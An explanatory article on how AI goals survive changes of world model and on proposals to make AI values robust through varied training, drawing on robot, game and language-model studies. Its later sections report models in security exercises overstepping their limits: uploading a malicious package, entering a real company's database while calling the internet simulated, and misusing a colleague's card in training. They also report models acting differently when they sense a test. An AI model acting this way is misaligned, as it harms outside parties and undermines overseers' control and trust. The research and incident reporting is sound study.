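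De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points, and the first three columns of the table show the best result. The last column applies the same map to a goal de Blanc did not consider, standing on the third of the four squares.

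| Square in the new corridor | Matching square in the old corridor | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With de Blanc's goal, the agent goes to the new right end, as common sense suggests. The other goal is harder because "the third square from the left" and "one step from the right end" were the same place in the old model. In the new one they are squares 3 and 4, and the method favors square 4. The designer may have meant square 3, but neither model contains that information. The two descriptions are like a goal and its proxy, except that they diverged because the agent's model was corrected, not because the corridor changed.

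De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It doesn't handle continuous states or time steps of different lengths. Both models must also share the same actions and sensor readings, so the method can't be used for a robot that gains a camera or a leg. It works best when the two models are nearly the same. *What's a good ontology?* (2015), a blog post that discusses de Blanc's paper, notes that much work remains to determine when changing the number of variables in a model leaves its answers the same.

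### Concept extrapolation

Armstrong has suggested that ontological crises and failures in unfamiliar environments may be the same problem. In both cases, an agent relied on regularities that no longer hold, either because its surroundings changed or because it came to understand them better. On AXRP, Armstrong described a continuum from changes of ontology to the question of whether a car is still a car after someone repaints it.

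Armstrong proposes solving this with concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept sensibly from the old situation to the new one. In one example, an AI earns reward for producing images with the label "happy". At first, every happy image shows a smiling face with the word "happy" written on it, and every sad one shows an unsmiling face with the word "sad". Then the AI learns to edit the text. It should notice that the face and the word no longer have to match, and propose a separate reward for each so that someone can choose between them.

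An image contains far more than two features, so the AI also has to work out which candidates to propose. Armstrong's group studied this with pictures of one handwritten digit above another. In the labeled examples, the two digits always matched. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit predicts the label equally well. If the AI then sees many unlabeled pictures with a zero above a one, it becomes useful to distinguish top from bottom, whereas digits with mismatched halves would make it useful to distinguish left from right. New data can therefore show which features can differ from each other, even if it doesn't show which of them matters.

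Critics object that the two kinds of failure have different causes. An image classifier that has seen only black cats and white dogs will probably mistake a white cat for a dog, but its ontology hasn't changed, because it still receives the same kind of pixels and chooses between the same two labels. The diamond maximizer failed because it revised its own model of the world. More varied training examples would therefore help the classifier but would not have helped the diamond maximizer. Armstrong answers that the remedies may still be similar once a failure has begun, since either system could notice that something is wrong and act cautiously or ask for help.

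The experiments so far are nearer the repainted-car end of the continuum. When Armstrong and colleagues tested their algorithm in CoinRun, the coin moved, but coins and walls were still the same things. *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026), a later post, describes another success, in which the algorithm learned to separate tanks from the dark weather they were photographed in. Armstrong also warns that an ordinary image model could pass this test just by having seen enough tanks in all kinds of weather.

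Armstrong now argues that extending values is strictly harder than extending scientific concepts. Scientists refined the concept of heat and abandoned vitalism, the idea that living things contain a special life force. An AI whose goal is to prevent suffering can't abandon the concept of suffering just because its best model of the world doesn't include it.

### Natural abstractions

On a more hopeful view, good models of the world tend to share high-level categories even when their lower-level details differ. Defenders of these "natural abstractions" expect very different minds to arrive at many of the same concepts. Some expect similar concepts even in universes with other laws of physics, as long as causes act locally in space and time. If this view is right, the diamond maximizer's nuclear model would contain something very like "diamond", and rebinding would mostly mean finding it.

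Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a version of this for two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>. Each agent explains the observations with a hidden variable, or latent, of their own. Alice's latent is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once Alice knows the latent, *X*<sub>1</sub> provides no further information about *X*<sub>2</sub>.
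- **Redundancy.** Either observation alone is enough to work out the latent.

Temperature is an example. Someone can learn the temperature of a gas at equilibrium from any sizable chunk of it, and once they know it, they can learn almost nothing more about a distant chunk from the details of this one.

If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's latent satisfies mediation, then Bob's latent determines Alice's. Each observation contains the information in Alice's latent, and Bob's latent must contain any information the observations share, or it would not fully explain how they are related. The converse also holds, because Bob could use either *X*<sub>1</sub> or *X*<sub>2</sub> as his latent, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if she can work out her latent from either one alone.

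The theorem allows for small errors. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. A person who saw only the second batch could nearly always tell which side was more common in the first, with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knew the coin's bias could tell too, with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty, compared with 1 bit for a guess.

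A puck's position is roughly natural in this sense. If *X*<sub>1</sub> describes the left half of the puck and *X*<sub>2</sub> the right half, either half shows where the whole puck is. If the puck breaks and the halves slide apart, neither half shows where the other is. The redundancy condition then fails, so the theorem gives no guarantee about "the puck's position" in the case where the arm would need one.

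Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that a natural latent does not always exist. Their guarantee also requires the two agents to agree in their predictions about the chosen observations, and the agents still have to find out which of their concepts correspond.

Even a perfect translation may not preserve what someone cared about. On AXRP, Armstrong said that the everyday concept of temperature has two modern descendants, the physicist's quantity and the neuroscience of feeling hot or cold. The theorem identifies the physicist's quantity as the one that carries over between models of a gas. But if the original goal was to keep people comfortable, the neuroscience matters more.

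### Choices that data do not settle

Others argue that rebinding always involves a judgment about values. *Rescuing the utility function*, an article on the mathematics and AI alignment website Arbital, describes people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could conclude either that warmth never existed and nothing they valued is real, or that warmth consists of moving particles and is as valuable as ever.

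Arbital recommends the second response as a default: if something valuable turns out to consist of parts, people should feel about the parts as they felt about the whole. But the article presents this as advice about what to value, not as a discovery. Someone who no longer cares about warmth and someone who values the motion of particles are both consistent, so wanting to be consistent doesn't help a confused person choose between the two positions. The default also gives less guidance if people had used "warmth" for both fireplaces and chili peppers. Physics can show that these are different phenomena, but not whether people should still value both as they valued warmth.

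*Science-informed normativity* (2022) describes how this could lead two people who start with nearly the same values, and learn the same facts, to end up with different values. Both think it is wrong to coerce anyone. Both then come to see a mind as a collection of parts that can put pressure on one another, for example through guilt. One decides that the rule against coercion covers only other people. The other decides that it is also wrong to force oneself, and begins to ignore some feelings of duty.

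The best reply to this position is that an agent may not have to choose. Many concepts have one obvious successor. For example, people kept valuing one another after they learned that bodies are made of atoms. For less clear cases, Armstrong suggests that the agent hedge by pursuing several interpretations at once, with diminishing returns on each so that it neglects none. A diamond maximizer that was unsure whether carbon-14 diamonds count could make mostly ordinary diamonds and lose little under either definition.

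Hedging fails when the interpretations are opposites. Daniel Filan, host of AXRP, gave the example of someone who wants a high bank balance. The evidence fits both "I always want it high" and "I want it high until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and then I want it low". Once the blockchain reaches that length, no balance satisfies both. Armstrong agreed that such goals are very hard to combine, and proposed ignoring any interpretation that suddenly reverses for no apparent reason. This rule excludes the blockchain interpretation, but Armstrong conceded that people use their own judgment to decide which changes are relevant. An agent that hedges still needs someone to choose the interpretations and how much weight each one gets.

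### How close robot experiments come

A typical robot policy can't have an ontological crisis like the diamond maximizer's, because its set of inputs is fixed. Experiments in which engineers changed robots' bodies, sensors or state descriptions come closest to a change of ontology.

LocoFormer, the policy trained on randomly generated robots, controlled ten bodies it had never trained on. A new body is a larger change than a new friction coefficient because it changes what an action does and even which limbs exist. But the designers had chosen a goal that did not depend on the body. The task was always to follow a movement command, which has a meaning for any robot that can move.

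The GenMimic humanoid is a closer parallel because copying a human movement depends on the body. A person's pose has no exact equivalent on a robot with different proportions and joints. People and their software converted each pose and made the value judgment to give the hands more weight than the legs. This was a small case of rebinding, but they did it before the policy received its targets.

Robots have also had to work with new sensors. The Rubik's cube hand completed fewer than half as many moves when it relied on cameras instead of sensors inside the cube, but the cameras measured the same face angles, so the description of the cube stayed the same. The description did change for the humanoid that learned to get up after falls, because its student policy had only depth images in place of the teacher's exact description of the ground. The student learned to connect the two descriptions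 because the simulator could supply both for the same moment, along with the action the teacher would take. An agent that has just discovered nuclear physics has no teacher that can already act on the new description.

Some systems learn their own description of the state. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) trained agents on 500 CoinRun levels and then moved them to harder ones. The researchers had the agents' world models redraw scenes from the game to show what the models had captured. Their method's model included new enemies that the comparison models missed. This comes closest to an agent adding to its list of things in the world, although it happened in a video game and not on a robot. The new enemies also didn't change the goal, which was still the coin.

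In all these experiments, either the goal kept its meaning or people translated it into the new description. Breaking the puck would be a different test because the arm's network takes only one puck position as input, so an engineer would have to decide what the motion-capture system should report for two halves. If it reported the midpoint, the arm could earn full reward with the halves on opposite sides of the target, each ten centimeters away and too far to count as delivered.

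## Proposals to make AI values robust by training in varied worlds

Robot engineers randomize their simulators so that skills learned in simulation still work on real robots. Some researchers hope that varied training could make an AI's values similarly robust. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, which Seth Herd posted in January 2026, proposes training language models on more kinds of decisions in more varied contexts. Alex Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) is a story about a robot that learns to value diamonds. *Inner Alignment via Superpowers* (2022) proposes occasionally giving an agent abilities it normally lacks. Also in 2022, Jacob Cannell proposed testing AI designs in simulated societies. All four are still mostly plans, so the best evidence about them comes from robots, games and, recently, language models.

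| Proposal | What varies | Where the training signal comes from | What should stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herd's broader training set | The decisions a model faces and the details around them | Judgments about the right decision in each scenario | The principles behind the decisions |
| Turner's diamond story | The objects near a robot and the tasks it has to complete | Rewards for approaching real diamonds | A concept of "diamond" and an attraction to it |
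| Superpowers | What the agent's actions can do | A reward function that is correct in every world the agent can create | The objective that earns reward |
| Cannell's simulated societies | The design of the agents and the situations they live through | Researchers' assessment of how the agents treat one another | Concern for others |

### Irrelevant details and new decisions

Herd uses an analogy about forks to explain the difference between two ways of broadening training. Suppose a network has learned to recognize plain forks with three to five tines. Its trainers can easily add forks with patterned surfaces, because a patterned fork is still a fork. But if they add an object with six tines, someone has to decide whether it counts as a fork.

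For a language model, the irrelevant details include the length and setting of a conversation. The new decisions are ones a chatbot rarely faces. In one of Herd's examples, a user argues convincingly that the model must copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. In another, the model realizes it could influence people so that the world ran in ways almost everyone would prefer. Herd would generate many versions of such scenarios, including deliberately difficult ones, and reward the model for deciding well. These scenarios would make up a small share of training to keep the cost down.

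Physics randomization involves only the easier of these tasks, because a robot arm's goal stays the same when the table is slippery.

### A drone that learned from unrealistic hallways

Herd's precedent from robotics is a study of indoor flight. Sadeghi and Levine (2016), in *CAD2RL*, trained a drone controller entirely on simulated camera images. They designed 12 hallways, used nine of them for training, and randomized the wall textures, lighting and furniture. The results were far from photorealistic. Until a collision ended the episode, the reward at each step was

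$$R = \min\left(1,\ \frac{d-r}{\tau-r}\right)$$

where *d* is the distance to the nearest obstacle, *r* is the drone's radius and τ is a small threshold distance. The drone had no destination. Sadeghi and Levine varied its surroundings, mostly their appearance, but not its physics or its objective.

In two university buildings, a real drone flown by the controller trained with reinforcement learning had 6 collisions in 164 meters in one and 4 in 55 meters in the other. With a simpler controller, which had learned only to predict whether there was a meter of free space ahead, it had 13 in 162 meters and 7 in 53 meters. Both controllers were trained in the randomized simulator, so the flights show the benefit of reinforcement learning and not of randomization.

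The evidence for randomization comes from a separate test, in which networks had to find the free space in 620 real photographs. A network trained on randomized textures and lighting did better than one trained on the same nine hallways without that variation. It also did better than a network trained on a realistic model of a hallway in one of the test buildings.

On one flight, the drone crashed into a glass door that reflected the hallway behind it. Throughout training, which included no reflective doors, staying away from obstacles and flying toward what looked open had meant flying in the same directions. A single camera image may not have been enough to detect the glass, so this was probably a failure of perception, and more wall textures would not have prevented it.

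The drone study therefore supports varying the irrelevant details, at least for perception. It offers no evidence about new decisions because the drone never had to make any.

### Who judges the new decisions

The game experiments give more support for adding new decisions, since agents learned the intended goal better when the coin was moved in a few CoinRun levels than when the obstacles were varied in all of them. A small share of unusual scenarios could be enough for a language model too, if the intended value and a proxy require different behavior in them. But the share needed for domain randomization to work differed from game to game, so a language model might need a larger one.

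In those games, a program always had the location of the coin or the cheese. In Herd's scenarios, people or other models have to judge which decision is right, so their approval becomes a possible proxy. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent whose training labels are always correct. The agent could learn to predict either the correct labels or the labels a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, but they give different answers on adversarial code the training didn't cover.

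Herd raised a similar problem when discussing the proposal with readers. A model might have separate concepts for honesty when someone can tell and honesty when it matters, and training for honesty could strengthen mostly one of them. To separate the two, developers would need situations in which they can catch a lie but the model believes nobody can.

A reader also asked how anyone could identify the relevant dimensions of variation in text. Herd replied that nobody knows. The problem is easier for robot engineers, who can choose a range for a numerical parameter such as friction.

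Herd cautions that broader training doesn't directly address mesa-optimization, in which a trained system itself searches for ways to achieve its own objective. Herd also warns that broader training could seem to help at first and then fail when it matters most.

Herd's most distinctive worry is that training a model to reason about its own goals could amount to lying to it. For example, developers might train a system to seek power ruthlessly and to reason well, then add a final stage that teaches it to conclude that it is a helpful assistant. Herd expects a strong reasoner to decide that it had been mistaken about its goals. If the rest of its training contains no strong argument for other goals, the same final stage could lead it to settle on the goals its developers want.

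### Diamonds and decoys

Turner chose diamonds to avoid having to define human values. The story is not about safety. The AI in it takes over the world and kills everyone, and Turner counts the training as a success if it then makes a lot of diamonds. The training has these stages:

1. A large model learns to predict many kinds of data, and in doing so forms concepts of the things in the world, including diamonds.
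2. It learns to control a robot by imitating people in simulation, and engineers transfer it to real hardware.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards it for approaching a diamond. The designers sometimes replace the diamond with a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object, and penalize it for approaching those.
4. The tasks become harder, from walking to a diamond to winning at chess and solving mazes. Each ends with a diamond and a reward.
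5. The AI comes to understand its own training. If it mainly wants diamonds by then, it tries to avoid changes that would make it want them less.

The hardware trials support the transfer in stage 2. The decoys in stage 3 are distinguishing situations, because a robot attracted to shiny things loses reward when it approaches the white object. The game experiments suggest that such decoys can work. However, a decoy can only rule out a proxy that someone has thought to include.

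Stage 4 is weaker because every completed task ends with a diamond, so "finish the task" and "get the diamond" earn the same reward. The sapphires and chairs don't separate these goals. Separating them would require tasks in which finishing brings no diamond, or in which the robot can get a diamond by giving up.

Turner expects the AI to pick up additional values, such as winning games, and doesn't consider them fatal. Turner calls each one a "shard", an influence on decisions that is active only in some situations. The shard for diamonds should become the strongest because diamonds are present every time the AI earns a reward, whereas chess is present only some of the time. But the AI also finishes something every time it earns a reward, so a shard for finishing things could become just as strong.

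The story depends on early values lasting. Once the robot is attracted to diamonds, later rewards should strengthen that attraction instead of replacing it. Brown and Young's maze agents kept some of their early values, but the effect of training order was small, and an early proxy could last as well as an early goal. One reader doubted that the effect would survive in very large networks, which may strengthen every explanation that fits the rewards instead of building on the earliest one.

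Turner doesn't think the AI needs an exact definition of a diamond. If its decisions depend on how strongly something activates its diamond concept, it will steer toward typical diamonds and can ignore borderline cases. But Turner leaves open how the AI's values would handle a change in its ontology. For example, an AI that believed it was a robot might discover that it runs on a server farm, and its attraction to being "near" diamonds would have to be redefined in terms of its new world model (utility rebinding).

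### Whether the attraction to diamonds would last

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where the diamond problem originated, doubted that this training would produce a capable AI that valued diamonds. He argued that a robot trained only to reach diamonds never learns to think, and that if its designers add tasks that require thought, the rewards will also encourage other internal goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner replied that the chess games and mazes are there to teach it to think, and that other goals can exist alongside the one for diamonds.

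Soares also expected the robot to learn proxies, such as liking things that glitter, stones with a certain cut or being close to diamonds. Turner agreed that this was one of the main ways the story could fail, but thought that fairly simple changes to the training might prevent it. The game experiments support both views, since agents readily learned proxies and small changes to the training levels often stopped them from doing so.

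Their deepest disagreement is about what happens when the AI examines its values and resolves conflicts between them. Soares argued that nobody can predict the result from how strong each value seems beforehand. For example, someone may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only slightly uneasy about it, yet decide on reflection that the unease was right.

Turner answered that an AI choosing plans mainly by how many diamonds they produce would reject any plan to adopt values that would lead to fewer diamonds. This assumes that diamonds still dominate the AI's choices when it begins to reflect on its values. Another participant in the discussion suggested that the values most closely tied to planning and reflection, such as a drive to seek power or do science, would have more influence over the outcome.

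The robot experiments can't settle this. None of the robots could examine its own objective, let alone change it.

### Changing what the agent can do

Decoys only help if designers think of the right ones. *Inner Alignment via Superpowers* proposes having the agent look for them itself. At random times in training, the agent could move the coin, teleport, walk through walls or rewrite any square of a grid world. The training would also encourage it to try things when it was unsure whether they would earn reward. An agent that had seen only yellow coins might create a yellow line and earn nothing, then create a red coin and earn the usual reward. It would learn that coins earn reward whatever their color.

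Some of these powers would be more useful than others. Teleporting and walking through walls change the transition dynamics, as a new friction coefficient does. If the cheese is always in the corner, a mouse that teleports to the corner gets the cheese every time, so training still doesn't distinguish the goal of reaching the cheese from the goal of reaching the corner. The power to move the cheese would distinguish them, as it did when ACCEL could edit the cheese's position.

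The proposal also aims to stop agents from valuing things that are useful only as means, such as the keys in the keys-and-chests game. If an agent could sometimes open chests without keys, collecting keys would waste time in those episodes.

A reader objected that designers could make the same changes at random instead of giving the agent powers. The researchers agreed that the difference was small for agents without a world model, but still expected an agent to be better at finding its own difficult cases in complicated environments. They saw more benefit for agents that plan with a world model. Such an agent could rewrite the imagined state of the world, and a utility function would score the result. Like minimax-regret training, this requires the utility function to score situations correctly even when they are far from ordinary.

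Another risk was that an agent that could always teleport to the coin would never learn to get there on foot, so the researchers proposed limiting such powers and making them available only occasionally. The agent might then pursue the coin when it had powers and something else when it didn't, but the researchers hoped that a single goal for both cases would be simpler to learn.

Greater ability can reveal a conflict between goals, as it did for Shah and colleagues' tree-chopping agent. Giving agents great power early in training could expose such problems sooner. But another reader doubted that good behavior at one level of ability and on a few examples at the next would extend to level one million. LocoFormer's success in new bodies doesn't resolve this doubt, because the model received its commands as an input. The proposal describes a grid-world experiment but reports no results.

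### Societies of simulated agents

Cannell's essay *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* proposes putting learning agents in simulated societies with little technology. Researchers would observe how the agents treated one another, keep the designs that produced the most altruistic agents, and repeat the process with improved versions. The agents would know nothing about computers, so they would have no reason to suspect that their world was simulated.

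A long-running society could reveal conflicts that short tasks miss, as longer episodes did with Shah and colleagues' shield-collecting agent. But in any society whose members remember how others treated them, kindness also brings help in return, so an agent could learn to seek that help rather than to be altruistic. Telling the two apart would require agents powerful enough to ignore everyone else's opinion.

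The transfer to reality would be much harder for an altruistic agent than for a robot arm. The agent would have to learn that its neighbors had been software and that it should now care about people of a different kind. The hardware trials did not test such a change.

Cannell's precaution about computers would also be hard to apply to today's language models, which learn from text that discusses simulations and AI testing at length.

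### Worlds that an agent takes for tests

Randomization helps a puck-pushing policy by making the real table resemble one more simulated table. Sadeghi and Levine give a similar explanation for their drone, that wider variation is more likely to include the properties of the real world. The puck-pushing policy has no concept of a test, but for an AI that knows what a simulation is, this resemblance can cause problems. The AI may behave well only because it thinks someone is testing it, or badly because it thinks nothing around it is real.

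One of Herd's readers pointed out that Anthropic seemed to have tried something like the broader training set on its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which apparently made the model more aware of being evaluated. Herd agreed that the attempt seemed to have backfired, and suggested that the examples had been so few and so similar that the model could recognize them as tests. Herd thought more varied contexts might help, but wasn't sure how much.

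The opposite error contributed to real attacks. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which its models broke into other organizations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository for Python packages. Fifteen outside systems installed it. The model then used a password or similar credential that one of those systems had leaked to enter a real company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as simulated.

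Anthropic took each piece of evidence the model had seen and showed it, without the surrounding history, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the evidence came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described the evidence as real in only 1% of cases. An unnamed research model made a similar but smaller error. It recognized 31% of the evidence as real while working out where it was, whereas a separate copy recognized 66%.

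A mistaken belief only partly explained the model's behavior. Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's decision to upload the package, with stronger signs that the systems were real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time, as before. It stopped uploading the package by the original route only when told explicitly that it had reached the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

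Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward continuing the task. On this reading, "it's a simulation" was partly an excuse, so teaching the model to recognize reality more accurately would solve only part of the problem.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. Extra evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the share of replays in which the model engaged with the system from 69% to 23%. A firm instruction from the user reduced it to zero.

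Anthropic suggests that training may encourage models to assume they are in a simulation, because many training environments are simulations. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model used this assumption to justify reckless or dishonest behavior. In one, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card and reasoned that this was fine in a sandbox. The card was indeed fake, so the episode could not be used to distinguish the rule "never use someone else's card" from "never use someone else's real card".

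Developers can't let a model misuse real cards in training, but they can penalize it for misusing fake ones. The model would then be penalized even when its excuse, that the card is fake, was true. The puck policy's reward similarly never depends on whether the table is simulated.

### Language models trained in more varied environments

Anthropic also tested the effect of varied training. Some of its training environments make an ordinary task impossible, for example by adding a legitimate restriction that blocks the only solution. The model earns reward only if it accepts failure and doesn't try to get around the restriction. These environments distinguish the goal "finish the task" from the goal "finish the task within the rules", which lead to the same behavior whenever the rules allow a solution.

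Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and trained it further with a broader set of these environments. It then compared this model with the final Mythos 5, which came from the same midway version. Both faced simulated scenarios that tempted them to explain away rules or evidence. A grading model scored the bias in their reasoning from 1 (best) to 10.

| Model | Mean score | Median score |
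|---|---|---|
| Shared starting point | 5.2 | 6 |
| After training with more alignment environments | 2.8 | 2 |
| Final Mythos 5 | 4.1 | 4 |

This is the most direct evidence so far that broader training can change how a language model behaves in situations like those behind the incidents. The better model trained on more alignment environments as well as a more diverse set, so the result doesn't show that variety caused the improvement. Anthropic had chosen the scenarios because they produced biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and other models, which may have made the final Mythos 5 look worse than it would on fresh scenarios.

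Anthropic once trained a version of Mythos 5 on early environments of this kind. It released a version trained without them, partly because weak evidence suggested they made the model lazy and partly because employees found that version more usable. The released version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic now considers leaving the environments out a mistake.

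Later models did better in a simulated repeat of the security exercise. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Since they were right, the test can't show whether they would have avoided these actions in a real environment.

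Other recent experiments vary the documents a model is trained on instead of the tasks it performs. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a "model spec", a description of how a developer wants its AI to behave, and then gave them the usual training on examples of good behavior. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values if their documents had described different specs. The examples alone didn't determine the values, just as a corridor where the cheese never moves doesn't determine an agent's goal.

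The documents can also do harm. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues in which training on synthetic documents about misaligned AI increased misaligned behavior, while documents about well-behaved AI appeared to reduce it.

These studies suggest a way to test both halves of Herd's proposal. Researchers could train two copies of one model on equal numbers of scenarios. The first copy's scenarios would put familiar decisions in many new settings, and the second copy's would put new decisions, such as whether to give up on an impossible task, in a few familiar settings. If language models resemble the game agents, the second copy should be better at following the rules when they conflict with finishing a task. The first copy might be better at recognizing when the rules apply.
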